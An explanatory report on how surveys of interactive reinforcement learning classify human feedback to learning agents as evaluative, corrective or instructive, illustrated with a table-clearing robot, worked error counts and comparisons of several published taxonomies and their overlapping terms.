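# Evaluative, corrective and instructive human feedback to learning agents: how surveys classify it and where the classes overlap

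## Learning agents, human teachers, and the difference between rating and instructing

A learning agent is a program or robot that learns which actions to choose. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total. A person can teach the agent by rating what it did, telling it what it should have done instead, or telling it what to do before it acts. Researchers call these evaluative, corrective and instructive feedback.

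Evaluative feedback indicates how good an observed behaviour was without indicating a better one. Corrective feedback also responds to observed behaviour, but it conveys what the agent should have done instead, or at least the direction in which to change. Instructive feedback conveys what to do or what to aim for, and does not need to refer to earlier behaviour. In the broad sense, feedback is any signal that a person gives to change what the agent learns, but some authors reserve the word for signals about past behaviour, and some use "instructive feedback" for corrections as well.

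Agents can learn from rewards alone, without a human teacher. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) explain why researchers use a teacher anyway. Trial and error takes many repetitions, which limits its use on complex real-world problems. Designers can speed it up with extra rewards for intermediate steps, but choosing those rewards well generally takes expert knowledge. An agent that experiments freely may also do something unsafe.

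### The vocabulary of a learning agent

A household robot might have the job of clearing the table after dinner. Its state at any moment is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as which dishes are still on the table, where the arm is, and whether the gripper holds anything. In each state the robot chooses an action, such as closing the gripper on a glass or fetching the tray. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. Policies are usually probabilistic, and learning changes the probabilities. With four glasses on the table, for example, the robot might pick up the nearest glass with probability 0.7 and fetch the tray with probability 0.3.

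The reward is the number the robot receives after an action, say 1 for each glass that reaches the cupboard and 0 for everything else. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps following its policy. In most formulations, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … are together worth r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

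An action that earns no immediate reward can still have a higher value than one that does. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are four glasses on the table. If the robot carries them by hand, one on every other step, its rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and their discounted total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + 0.53 = 3.00. If it spends one step fetching the tray and one step loading it, then delivers all four glasses on the third, its rewards are 0, 0, 4, and the total is 4 × 0.81 = 3.24. Fetching the tray is therefore the better choice, but to an owner who watches only the first step, the robot seems to be abandoning its task.

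The survey literature writes all this down as a Markov decision process: a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities T with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function R, and γ. Najar and Chetouani give the value of a state s under a policy π as

V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ Pr(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

The value of a state is an average over the actions the policy might pick there, where each action contributes its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest value. When it knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities beforehand, it has to learn from experience, either by estimating them or by finding a good policy without estimating them.

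A trajectory is the record of that experience as a sequence of states and actions. An episode is a complete run, from the full table to the empty one. A segment is any stretch of a trajectory, such as the few seconds when the gripper closes on a glass and lifts it.

### Eight things the owner might signal

The robot's owner is in the room while it works. She isn't a programmer, and she reacts as people do when they teach someone a chore. She might give any of the following eight signals.

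1. **Thumbs down.** The robot has just pushed a glass to the edge of the table.
2. **"The second try was better."** The robot has stacked the plates twice, in two different ways.
3. **"You should have used the tray."** The robot has carried the glasses to the kitchen one at a time.
4. **"Further left."** The gripper is coming down beside a cup.
5. **"Use the tray."** The robot has not started yet.
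6. **"The glasses belong in the cupboard."** She mentions no movement at all, only where things should end up.
7. **"Glass breaks easily."** This is a fact about the world, and it bears on a great many actions without naming any of them.
8. **Taking hold of the arm.** She grips the robot's arm and steers it around a vase.

All eight could change what the robot learns, but they differ in how much she has to know to give them. To give a thumbs down, she only has to see that something went badly, while to say "use the tray" she has to know that there is a tray and that it suits the job. They also differ in how much they leave for the robot to work out. After the thumbs down it still has to find a better action, and after "glass breaks easily" it has to connect a general fact with the speed of its gripper.

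### Sutton and Barto's test

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, distinguish rating from instructing by whether the signal depends on the agent's action. Purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action taken, while purely instructive feedback is independent of it. The test is whether the signal would have been different if the agent had acted differently in the same situation.

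Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions and picks action 32. An evaluative signal might be a score of 7.2. This gives some idea of how good action 32 was, but 7.2 could be the best score available or the worst, and the agent can only find out by trying other actions. An instructive signal would identify action 67 as correct, whichever action the agent had picked. If s is the situation, a the action taken and a* the correct action, a purely evaluative signal is a function f(s,a), while a purely instructive one is a*(s), which does not depend on a.

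Instruction of this kind is the basis of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. Sutton and Barto remark that a signal independent of the action is not really feedback, which may be one reason some later authors keep the word for reactions to past behaviour.

An agent that receives only evaluations has to search for the best action, while an agent with a reliable instructor does not. Sutton and Barto tested ways of searching on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each, where every action gave a noisy reward around its own average. A learner that always took the action with the highest average reward so far ended up earning about 1 per step, when about 1.55 was possible. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action had been disappointing and it never tried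 that action again. A learner that picked at random one time in ten usually found the best action, but because it kept experimenting, it could never choose that action more than 91 percent of the time.

Their textbook is mostly about rewards from an environment rather than signals from a person, but the test applies easily to both. A thumbs down is evaluative because it depends on what the robot did. If the robot had left the glass in the middle of the table, the owner would have given a thumbs up or no signal. "Use the tray" is instructive when the owner says it before the robot moves, since there is no action yet for it to depend on.

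Corrections are harder to classify because the robot's action determines whether the owner gives one, but not its content. Suppose the owner says, "you should have used the tray". The owner would have said nothing if the robot had used the tray, but would have named the tray whether the robot carried the glasses one by one, stacked them or slid them along the table. If a is the robot's action and a* is the action the owner wanted, the correction is silence when a = a*, and a* otherwise.

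Najar and Chetouani (2020), in the preprint of the same survey, describe corrective feedback as both implying that the performed action was wrong and informing the agent of the correct one. They add that because the correction comes after the action, the agent has to attach it to the state it was in before it acted, not its current state. Otherwise, a robot told "you should have used the tray" after clearing a table might fetch a tray for the table that is now empty.

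The owner's silence is also informative if she can be relied on to correct every mistake, because each action she leaves uncorrected has in effect received a good rating. If she corrects mistakes only when she feels like it, the robot can't assume that her silence means approval.

"Further left" is closer to a rating than the tray correction is. Whether the owner speaks and what the owner says both depend on what the robot did, because an owner who saw the gripper on the other side of the cup would have said "further right". Read strictly, the test therefore makes it evaluative. But unlike a plain rating, it rules out every position on one side of the gripper at once. The test thus classifies the pure cases clearly but leaves corrections somewhere between them, some nearer to one end than others.

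### Eight actions, one of them right

The size of these differences is easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand. The one that follows, including its arithmetic, was made up for this report and does not come from a published experiment.

The robot has to lift a long serving dish. It can grip the dish at eight points, numbered from left to right, and only one of them keeps the dish level. At the start, each point is equally likely to be the right one. The owner knows which it is and never makes a mistake. The robot never repeats a grip it knows to be wrong. How many wrong grips should one expect before the right one?

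With right/wrong ratings, the robot tries the eight grips in random order and rules out each one that fails. The right grip is equally likely to come at any position from first to eighth, so the robot is equally likely to make any number of errors from 0 to 7. The average is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7) / 8 = 28/8 = 3.5.

If the teacher says "higher" or "lower" after each error, the robot can use the order of the grips to halve the range each time. It tries grip 4 first and makes no errors if 4 is right. Otherwise it tries 2 or 6, and if that grip is right, it has made one error. Grips 1, 3, 5 and 7 each take two errors to reach, and grip 8 takes three. The average number of errors is (1×0 + 2×1 + 4×2 + 1×3) / 8 = 13/8 = 1.625.

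If the owner responds to an error by naming the right grip, the robot makes at most one error. Its first choice is wrong with probability 7/8, so it makes 0.875 errors on average. If she names the grip beforehand, it makes no errors.

The same reasoning for 100 grips gives the last column of the table.

| What the owner does | Expected errors, 8 actions | Expected errors, 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
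| Rates each action right or wrong | 3.5 | 49.5 |
| Answers each error with "higher" or "lower" | 1.625 | 4.8 |
| Answers each error with the right action | 0.875 | 0.99 |
| Names the right action beforehand | 0 | 0 |

A learner's errors grow in proportion to the number of possible actions when the teacher gives ratings, but only with the logarithm of that number when the teacher gives directions. If the teacher gives a correction that names the right action, the learner makes at most one error.

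The gaps have two causes. One is how much a signal narrows down the possibilities, measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Naming one of eight equally likely grips conveys 3 bits. After the first try, "higher", "lower" or "right" conveys about 1.4 bits on average, and a right/wrong rating only about 0.54, mostly because the robot should already expect to hear "wrong". The other cause is timing. The named correction conveys the same 3 bits as the instruction, provided that the robot can read silence as "right", but it comes one action later, and that delay accounts for the whole difference of 0.875 errors between them.

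The ratings in this example are more informative than pure evaluation, because the robot can stop looking once it hears "right". If the owner instead gave scores, and the robot did not know the highest score on her scale, it could not recognise the right grip even after trying it. It would have to try all eight grips before it could be sure.

#### What the example leaves out

Real teachers make mistakes, and the learner in the example handles them badly. If the teacher mistakenly gave the right grip a thumbs down, the robot would rule it out permanently and try the other seven without success. A learner that allows for error needs several ratings per action, so the total number of ratings rises. A single wrong instruction also does damage, because a robot that always assumes the instruction is correct will repeat the mistake until someone objects.

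When there are only two actions and the teacher is reliable, telling a learner that its action was wrong also tells it to take the other one. Noisy feedback makes this inference unreliable. Sutton and Barto consider two actions that succeed with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. Both fail at least 80 percent of the time, so a learner that treats each failure as proof that the other action was correct keeps switching between them and picks the better action only slightly more than half the time.

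The example also leaves out the teacher's effort. An owner who rates every grip gives 4.5 signals on average, including the final "right". One who corrects by naming the right grip speaks 0.875 times on average, but she has to watch every attempt. One who instructs speaks exactly once and need not watch afterward, although one time in eight the robot would have chosen correctly without her. These counts ignore that some signals are harder to produce than others. Many people can see at a glance that a dish is tilting but could not say which of eight grips would hold it level. They could not give the feedback in the last two rows of the table, even though a comparison by error counts alone would favor it.

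The robot in the example faces one situation, but clearing a table involves many. If it had to learn 20 unrelated situations with eight actions each, the expected errors would be 70 with ratings, 32.5 with directions and 17.5 with named corrections, and an owner who prefers to instruct would have to think of 20 separate instructions in advance. Situations are usually related, though. An agent that applies what it learned about one dish to the next needs far fewer signals of any kind, and a remark such as "the glasses belong in the cupboard" applies to every situation with a glass in it. The example also treats each action as immediately right or wrong, whereas in the calculation with the four glasses, the better first action showed no benefit until two steps later.

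### From the advice taker to advice, critique and demonstration

The wish to teach machines by talking to them is about as old as artificial intelligence. Najar and Chetouani trace it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people could give a machine good sense organs and teach it English much as they teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. John McCarthy made the first proposal for such a program in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which described an "advice taker" that would learn from what people told it. He had presented the paper in November 1958 at a symposium on the mechanization of thought processes in Teddington, England.

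In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky described the advice taker as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. The owner uses an imperative when she tells her robot "Use the tray" and a declarative when she tells it "Glass breaks easily", which leaves the robot to work out what to do. Both are instructive by Sutton and Barto's test, since neither depends on anything the robot has done.

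Two decades later, around 1980, Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues developed McCarthy's idea into a general framework, which Najar and Chetouani summarise in five steps. The system requests or receives advice, converts it into an internal representation, converts that into a form it can use, integrates the result into what it already knows, and evaluates the advice. Najar and Chetouani credit the same group with the first advice-taking system to be built, a card-playing agent whose teachers wrote concepts, rules and heuristics as expressions in the programming language LISP.

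The third step, operationalisation, was laborious. Jack Mostow's program FOO (First Operational Operationaliser) worked on advice for the card game hearts, in which players try not to win tricks that contain penalty points. *Example Learning System*, a set of teaching notes from Cardiff University, follows one piece of advice through the program. A person first had to rewrite "avoid taking points" as a LISP clause meaning roughly "avoid, during the trick, the event that I take points". FOO then replaced "avoid" and "trick" with their definitions. This produced a longer expression, with the goal that the player should receive no points in a scenario where each player plays a card and the winner takes the trick. The program still could not carry this out, though a human beginner would have understood the original three words at once. The instruction was complete in that it did not depend on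 any earlier play, but the learner still had most of the work to do. The eight-grip example does not show this work, because there an instruction names an action that the robot already knows how to perform.

Early work on advice-taking also covered learning from failure. RAND's *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement* explains how a system converts advice into behaviour, how unexpected or undesirable outcomes then prompt it to learn, and how to diagnose and repair the faults responsible. A person gives the instruction first, and the evaluation comes later from the results.

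As interactive reinforcement learning grew, researchers began to treat the kinds of teaching as separate methods. A common division, which Najar and Chetouani find in work from 2009 onwards, distinguishes learning from advice, learning from evaluative feedback (also called critique), and learning from demonstration, in which the teacher carries out the task and the agent learns from the recording. Corrections have no separate category, and the three categories overlap. "Advice" has the loosest meaning. Hayes-Roth's group used it for concept definitions, constraints on behaviour and rules of thumb. A 2009 definition limits it to suggesting an action when a certain condition holds, while one from 2011 includes any outside input the agent could use in making decisions. Some papers count evaluative feedback as advice, and a few even apply the word to demonstrations.

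## How published surveys classify human feedback

Several groups of researchers have published surveys that classify the ways of teaching an agent and try to settle the vocabulary. Their classifications differ because they use different criteria. One group sorts signals by whether they concern past or future behaviour, another by what the teacher is trying to do, and another by who controls the robot at the time. Nearly every survey has a class for ratings. Researchers disagree most about corrections, probably because corrections fall between evaluation and instruction on Sutton and Barto's test.

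### Past behaviour and future actions

Najar and Chetouani define advice as any teaching signal that a teacher can communicate without carrying out the task. This rules out demonstrations. They divide the rest as follows:

- General advice, which does not depend on the current situation
  - general constraints, such as definitions, limits on behaviour and rules of thumb
  - general instructions, such as if-then rules and step-by-step plans
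- Contextual advice, which depends on the situation in which the teacher gives it
  - guidance, about future actions
  - feedback, about past actions
    - evaluative feedback
    - corrective feedback

General advice contains everything the agent needs to use it. If the owner of the table-clearing robot writes "when there are more than three glasses on the table, use the tray", the robot can check the condition itself. General advice lets the teacher control how far it generalises, but to write it she has to know the task, the surroundings and the robot's sensors. Contextual advice is easier to formulate but more ambiguous, because it leaves part of the meaning unsaid. If she says "use the tray" as the robot approaches a crowded table, it has to work out whether she means this table, crowded tables or all tables.

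Authors use "guidance" loosely for almost any human help with learning. In the narrowest sense that Najar and Chetouani give it, the teacher suggests a limited set of actions for the agent to choose from. If the teacher suggests only one action, they call it a contextual instruction. In a low-level instruction, the teacher names the next action, such as closing the gripper, while in a high-level instruction the teacher names a goal and the agent has to find the several actions needed to reach it.

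The survey's evaluative class includes scores between −1 and 1, right/wrong labels, words of praise, and preferences, in which the teacher ranks two or more recorded runs instead of scoring one. Its corrective class includes corrective instructions, in which the teacher names the action the agent should have taken, and corrective demonstrations, in which the teacher shows the whole sequence of actions it should have taken. The survey sets demonstrations aside at the start, but it counts this kind as corrective feedback.

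Najar and Chetouani also arrange the forms of teaching on a spectrum, from most exploration by the agent to most control by the teacher: autonomous learning, in which the agent learns from rewards alone, then evaluative feedback, corrective feedback, guidance, instructions and demonstration. Cynthia Breazeal and Andrea Thomaz had earlier described this as a guidance-exploration spectrum. Najar and Chetouani call it the exploration-control spectrum to avoid confusion with guidance as a class.

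Ratings leave the agent more to search for than corrections do, as the robot's search for the right grip showed. Guidance narrows the agent's options before it acts, but the agent doesn't have to assume that a suggested action is the best one. It tries the action and learns from the result. With an instruction, it can treat the named action as correct and change its policy directly. A demonstration gives the teacher control over the task as well as the learning. A robot might ignore the words "use the tray", but it can't choose its own action while its owner is moving its arm.

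The order is plausible as a general tendency, but it does not hold for every signal, because how much a signal reveals depends on its content as well as its class. In the eight-grip example, a robot whose owner corrected its first error by naming the right grip made 0.875 errors on average. If she instead gives guidance beforehand by pointing out k grips, one of which is right, and the robot tries them in random order, it makes (k − 1)/2 errors on average. With six grips, that is 2.5 errors. Guidance does better than the correction only if she narrows the choice to one or two grips.

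Methods that give the teacher more control also require more work from the designer or the teacher. A designer can implement ratings with two buttons, whereas corrective instructions need a way to translate each signal into an action. Demonstrations require the teacher's continuous attention, while instructions can be sporadic. Najar and Chetouani add that a person with limited mobility might be unable to demonstrate a task but still able to give instructions for it.

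### The teacher's intention and eight other dimensions

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe each signal along nine dimensions, whereas a tree like this one gives it a single place. They started with 18 papers on natural-language feedback and added 22 on human feedback in reinforcement learning, from which they derived six dimensions. They then used a keyword search to expand the survey to 141 papers, published between 2008 and 2024, and increased the number of dimensions to nine. Four contributors held the main discussions, and six experts joined an additional session.

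| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the person is trying to do | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none |
| Expression | Whether the system can use the signal directly or has to interpret it | Explicit, implicit |
| Engagement | Whether the person volunteers the signal or answers a query | Proactive, reactive |
| Target relation | Whether the signal concerns one thing or compares several | Absolute, relative |
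| Content level | Whether it concerns particular behaviour, a feature, or the circumstances of the feedback | Instance, feature, meta-level |
| Target actuality | Whether the person has observed the behaviour or imagines it | Observed, hypothetical |
| Temporal granularity | How much behaviour it covers | State, segment, episode, entire behaviour |
| Choice set size | How many options the person can choose from | Binary, discrete, infinite |
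| Exclusivity | Whether the agent has other sources of feedback | Single, mixed |

Suppose the robot stacks the plates in two ways and its owner remarks, "the second try was better". Her intent is to evaluate. The expression is implicit, because a program has to interpret her words, and the engagement is proactive, because nobody asked her. The remark is relative, concerns particular behaviour that she has observed, and covers two segments. It is also binary, because it picks one of two attempts. If the robot also receives rewards for putting away glasses, her remark is one of several sources of feedback.

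The intent dimension comes closest to the distinction between evaluative, corrective and instructive feedback. It has four values, which Metz and colleagues illustrate with a cleaning robot. To evaluate is to assess how well the agent is doing, for example by saying whether one liked the way it cleaned the furniture. To instruct is to communicate a desired behaviour or outcome, such as using a different type of cleaner. To describe is to supply additional information, such as a rule that wooden surfaces of this kind always need a special cleaner. The fourth value, none, covers reactions that the person does not intend as teaching, such as a grimace.

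Metz and colleagues place both physical and verbal corrections under "instruct", alongside demonstrations and advice about actions, rather than in a separate category. They reason that a person who corrects the agent has to imagine a better course of action or a better result.

They also express the difference in symbols. Let m be whatever the interface records, such as a button press or a sentence. A translation step turns m into a pair (T, r), where T is the target and r is the value attached to it. The target can be a single action in a state, a longer piece of behaviour, or a set of features. In an evaluation, the person supplies the value. In an instruction, she supplies the target. The system then sets r to 1 if it assumes she chose the best action, or to a lower positive value to allow for doubt. A description attaches a value to features of states or actions, and these features need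 not belong to a particular moment.

In this notation, a thumbs down might become (push the glass to the edge, −1), while "you should have used the tray" becomes (use the tray, 1). The second pair gives no value for what the robot did, which was to carry the glasses one by one. That fits the correction's place under "instruct", but it omits the implication, emphasised by Najar and Chetouani, that the performed action was wrong. A system could recover that implication by recording the correction as a comparison that ranks using the tray above carrying the glasses by hand. Metz and colleagues allow for this, since they list corrections as relative on the fourth dimension.

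### Feedback to language-model agents

*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) surveys systems in which people work with newer agents that use large language models to plan, operate software and hold conversations. It distinguishes four types of feedback, with definitions that fit work on documents and code particularly well.

Evaluative feedback assesses the agent's output with a ranking, a score or a yes or no. Corrective feedback is a direct edit or fix, as when a user rewrites a sentence the agent drafted. Guidance consists of instructions, critiques or demonstrations that the user offers proactively. The agent infers implicit feedback from what the user does, such as which products she clicks or how she adjusts a control. Zou and colleagues also classify "human action / control", which covers a person taking over part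 of the work, as implicit feedback.

The scheme also classifies these four types of feedback by granularity and phase. Feedback is holistic when one signal covers the entire output and segment-level when it covers a part, such as a paragraph or a block of code. It can come before, during or after the task. A score for a finished report is evaluative, holistic and post-task, while an edit to one paragraph halfway through is corrective, segment-level and during the task. The four types, two levels of granularity and three phases give 24 combinations.

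Zou and colleagues compare the types by how much effort they require from the user and how much information they give the agent. Ratings are easy to collect but give little indication of how to improve. Edits are much more informative but take more effort. Guidance can convey complex goals if the user specifies them clearly. Implicit signals need no extra work from the user but are ambiguous. They also distinguish "lazy" users, who typically provide only ratings, from "informative" users, who might demonstrate, refine the output or take over part of the task.

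The guidance class is very broad. In the survey's table of about 50 systems, roughly four in five receive guidance, while only about one in four receives evaluative feedback. These figures partly reflect how people use the agents, since almost every user has to tell the agent what to do. But the class also includes both commands given at the outset and detailed explanations of what went wrong. Najar and Chetouani would call the first guidance and the second feedback. A reader who knows only that a system "learns from guidance" in this broad sense therefore knows little about what its user has to provide.

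### Division by control, data or medium

*Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) classifies teaching by who is in control. The human has full control during a demonstration. In an intervention they share control, because the agent acts until the human takes over, and in an evaluation the agent has control. The paper proposes starting with demonstrations, then moving to interventions, evaluations, and finally reinforcement learning without the human. This is roughly the exploration-control spectrum in reverse, with the teacher giving up control as the agent improves.

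They claim only that their three classes cover most interactions, and spoken instructions do not fit them well. When the owner says "use the tray", the robot keeps control of its arm, so classifying feedback by who has control groups her remark with evaluations, although she has not evaluated anything.

The kind of data that passes from the person to the agent is the basis of another classification. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, cover five forms of human guidance:

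- a rating of the agent's decision
- a preference between two pieces of behaviour
- a high-level goal
- a demonstration in which the agent sees the resulting states but not the actions
- information about where the person directs her attention

The survey's five classes are alternatives to reward functions and ordinary demonstrations, so they are not meant to cover every kind of teaching. The survey separates preferences from ratings because a person who states a preference compares whole stretches of behaviour. High-level goals also have their own class, but corrections do not. The closest equivalent is DAgger, which the survey describes in its background material on imitation learning. This method collects demonstrations for the states the learner itself has reached.

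Robotics researchers often treat all of this feedback as a form of imitation. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, include any method in which a teacher takes part while an agent learns a task that involves a sequence of decisions. This includes demonstrations given during learning but excludes those recorded beforehand. They distinguish evaluative, preference and corrective feedback, so preferences are again a separate class. They compare the process to a tennis lesson, in which the coach demonstrates a stroke, shows how the student's attempt could have been better, suggests a small change of angle or force, and occasionally praises a good shot. In Najar and Chetouani's terms, the coach gives a demonstration, a corrective demonstration, a corrective instruction and evaluative feedback.

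Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, limit "feedback" to signals about how good or bad the agent's behaviour is, which excludes corrections. They classify feedback by the medium that carries it. Explicit feedback reaches the agent through a button or very simple language, implicit feedback through social cues such as facial expressions, and intrinsic feedback through biological signals such as brain activity. A thumbs down, a frown and a measured brain response to an error therefore belong to three different classes, even if they convey the same judgement.

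Other classifications are simpler. Bignold and colleagues use two classes, evaluative advice about what the agent has done and informative advice about what it should do. A correction that names the right action would presumably count as informative. Kaufmann and colleagues classify feedback along several dimensions, but more simply than Metz and colleagues, who note that Kaufmann's survey also covers human-computer interaction in less depth. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi wrote their 2020 review for specialists in that field. Poole and Lee describe it as a high-level account of contextual advice and of design principles for applications, so it is more a design guide than a theory of feedback signals.

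### The eight robot signals in the three main schemes

The table below applies the three fullest schemes to the eight signals the robot's owner might give. For the scheme with nine dimensions, it shows only the intent dimension. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a scheme's definitions, and the other placements follow from a directly stated definition, example or subtype.

| Signal | Najar and Chetouani | Metz and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
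|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | Evaluative feedback | Evaluate | Evaluative |
| "The second try was better" | Evaluative feedback | Evaluate | Evaluative |
| "You should have used the tray" | Corrective feedback | Instruct | Corrective or guidance* |
| "Further left" | Corrective feedback or contextual instruction* | Instruct | Corrective or guidance* |
| "Use the tray" | Contextual instruction | Instruct | Guidance |
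| "The glasses belong in the cupboard" | General instruction* | Describe or instruct* | Guidance* |
| "Glass breaks easily" | General constraint* | Describe* | Guidance, or information rather than feedback* |
| Taking hold of the arm | Corrective demonstration, or outside the scheme* | Instruct | Implicit |

The three schemes classify the thumbs down and the comparison in the same way. All three also classify "use the tray" as a way to direct the agent, but under different names.

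The surveys classify feedback such as "You should have used the tray" differently. Najar and Chetouani group it with ratings, because both concern past actions. Metz and colleagues group it with demonstrations, because in both cases the person supplies the desired behaviour. In Zou and colleagues' scheme, the class depends largely on who makes the change. A user who edits the agent's text is clearly giving corrective feedback, but a user who explains in words what to change might be offering either a fix, which is corrective, or a critique, which is guidance.

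"Further left" is hard to classify under any scheme that separates feedback on past actions from feedback on future ones. The owner says it while the gripper is still moving, so she is responding to the movement so far and directing the rest of it. Whether the remark counts as a correction or an instruction depends on where one action ends and the next begins. If lowering the gripper counts as a single action, the remark comes in the middle of it.

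The most extreme case is an owner moving the robot's arm herself. By Najar and Chetouani's definition she is demonstrating, so the signal is outside their survey unless it counts as correcting what the robot had just done or was about to do. Metz and colleagues list physical corrections under "instruct". Zou and colleagues classify direct human control as implicit feedback, although taking hold of a robot's arm is an overt act. Their label makes sense because the owner has not put anything into words, and the robot has to infer what she wants from how she moves it.

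### One term for several classes

Some of these differences are easy to miss because the surveys share a vocabulary. Najar and Chetouani's survey uses "critique" as a synonym for evaluative feedback, as do Waytowich and colleagues, and Metz and colleagues apply it to a yes/no judgement or a score. Zou and colleagues' survey uses it for a natural-language explanation of why the agent's output is wrong and how to improve it, and classifies it as guidance. If two papers report that an agent learned from critiques, one teacher may have pressed a button while the other wrote a paragraph, in which case comparing how many critiques each agent needed would be meaningless.

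"Instructive feedback" also has more than one meaning. Najar and Chetouani use it as another name for corrective feedback, which they define as following an action. Metz and colleagues use it for a wider class that includes corrections, advice and demonstrations, whether or not the agent has acted yet. If the owner says "use the tray" before the robot starts, Najar and Chetouani would call this an instruction but not instructive feedback.

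The meaning of "guidance" varies even more. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to all five of their forms of feedback, including ratings. Zou and colleagues use it for instructions, critiques and demonstrations. Najar and Chetouani treat it as the opposite of a rating and use it for advice about future actions, or in the strictest sense for a short list of actions to choose from.

Metz and colleagues define instructing as communicating a desired behaviour or outcome. A subgoal is a desired outcome, but their survey lists subgoals under "describe". Their notation may explain this. When an owner tells a robot "The glasses belong in the cupboard", the remark specifies only one feature of the desired state, the location of the glasses. Formally, it resembles a rule about features more than an action or a demonstration. The remark is therefore instructive by the verbal definition but descriptive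 by the list or the notation. The verbal definition seems the better guide, since the owner is telling the robot what to aim for.

"Implicit" has at least three meanings. Zou and colleagues use it for preferences that an agent infers from someone's actions, and Poole and Lee use it for judgements conveyed through social cues. Metz and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit feedback by whether the person gives it deliberately, but in practice they draw the line at whether a program has to interpret it. They therefore count natural language as implicit, even in their example of a person who deliberately tells the robot that she was not satisfied with its behaviour. A one-word comment such as "good" could be implicit for them but explicit for Poole and Lee, who include very basic language among the explicit media.

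The term "reactive" causes similar confusion. Najar and Chetouani call corrections reactive because they respond to what the agent did, while Metz and colleagues call feedback reactive if the system asked for it. If an owner says "you should have used the tray" without being asked, the feedback is reactive in the first sense and proactive in the second.

### Overlaps and gaps

Metz and colleagues require the dimensions of their classification to be exhaustive, orthogonal and relevant. Exhaustiveness means that the dimensions must accommodate every surveyed paper that describes a type of human feedback for training agents. Orthogonality means that significantly different approaches should fall into separate dimensions. Relevance means that each dimension should relate to communication between person and agent and help to derive quality measures and design requirements. These requirements do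 not guarantee that every signal has exactly one place in the classification, and they allow one signal to have two intentions.

Their scheme has broad coverage. The value "none" covers unintended reactions, and the meta-level covers remarks that most other schemes have no place for, such as a user's warning that her poor eyesight makes it hard to tell small objects apart. She has not rated, corrected or instructed the robot, but the robot would be wise to trust her judgements of small objects less. Although the scheme is exhaustive across 141 papers, it may not cover everything a person could do, such as signals given through new interfaces.

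Making the dimensions independent is harder. Their values allow 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 4,608 combinations, but the paper's table of established feedback types has 14 rows. Many of the unused combinations may be untried ideas, which the scheme is partly meant to reveal, but others are impossible. Unintentional feedback is implicit by definition in this scheme, which alone eliminates 576 combinations. The scheme also associates descriptive feedback with the feature level and nearly all other types with the instance level, so a signal's intent largely predicts its content level.

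Corrections are also hard to classify by target actuality. Metz and colleagues list them as feedback on observed behaviour, but also stress that a person giving corrective feedback has to imagine a hypothetical alternative. One of their examples of a hypothetical target is the remark that a robot carrying a wet mop should have walked around the carpet. Both descriptions are right because a correction involves both the behaviour that happened and an alternative that did not, so a dimension that allows only one value has to leave one of them out.

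Najar and Chetouani's taxonomy deliberately leaves out demonstrations. It still covers a great deal, partly because the channel doesn't affect the classification. Brain signals, for example, count as evaluative feedback if the agent uses them as ratings. General and contextual advice overlap. As Najar and Chetouani point out, a step-by-step plan amounts to a sequence of contextual instructions, and a teacher can add a general rule halfway through the task. The remaining difference is whether the advice includes the conditions under which it applies. This is easy to tell for a written rule, but harder for a spoken remark such as "the glasses belong in the cupboard", which could refer to tonight's glasses or to glasses in general.

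The four types in Zou and colleagues' survey overlap because "evaluative" and "corrective" describe what the user conveys, while "implicit" describes how the agent finds out. For example, a purchase that reveals which of two products a customer prefers is both evaluative and implicit feedback. A remark such as "Glass breaks easily" may not fit any of the four types. It might not be feedback at all, because Zou and colleagues' definition of human-agent systems separates providing information, such as constraints or domain expertise, from providing feedback. But they also count constraints that a user sets before the task as feedback from the setup phase.

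Their coding of published systems shows how hard the classes are to apply. They describe one driving system, in which a driver speaks to the agent, as an example of direct command, but code its feedback as demonstrations. They code another system as receiving guidance and evaluation in the form of scores and refinements, although they elsewhere define refinements as a subtype of corrective feedback. These may be slips in a long table, or the coders may have had to choose between classes that both fitted. Either way, anyone counting the systems that learn from corrections would have to check the original papers to see what the users did.

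## Evaluative feedback: rating what the agent did

Evaluative feedback rates behaviour without indicating a better action. Its simplest form is a binary rating, usually −1 or +1. A scalar rating can be any number in a range, such as −1 to 1, so it can also express how much better one action was than another. A categorical rating is a label such as "correct" or "wrong". It resembles a binary rating, but the designer must assign each label a number before a program can add the ratings up. Some systems use only praise. Najar and Chetouani cite one in which the teacher's signals were "Good!" and "Bravo!".

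Preferences can be counted as evaluations because the person chooses only from what the agent produced. They compare two things instead of rating one, though, and some surveys list them separately. Suppose the robot has stacked the plates twice and both stacks lean dangerously. The owner can truthfully say "the second try was better" while wanting neither stack, and her answer can't describe a stack the robot hasn't built. Preferences are also evaluative by Sutton and Barto's test, since two different attempts might have drawn a different answer.

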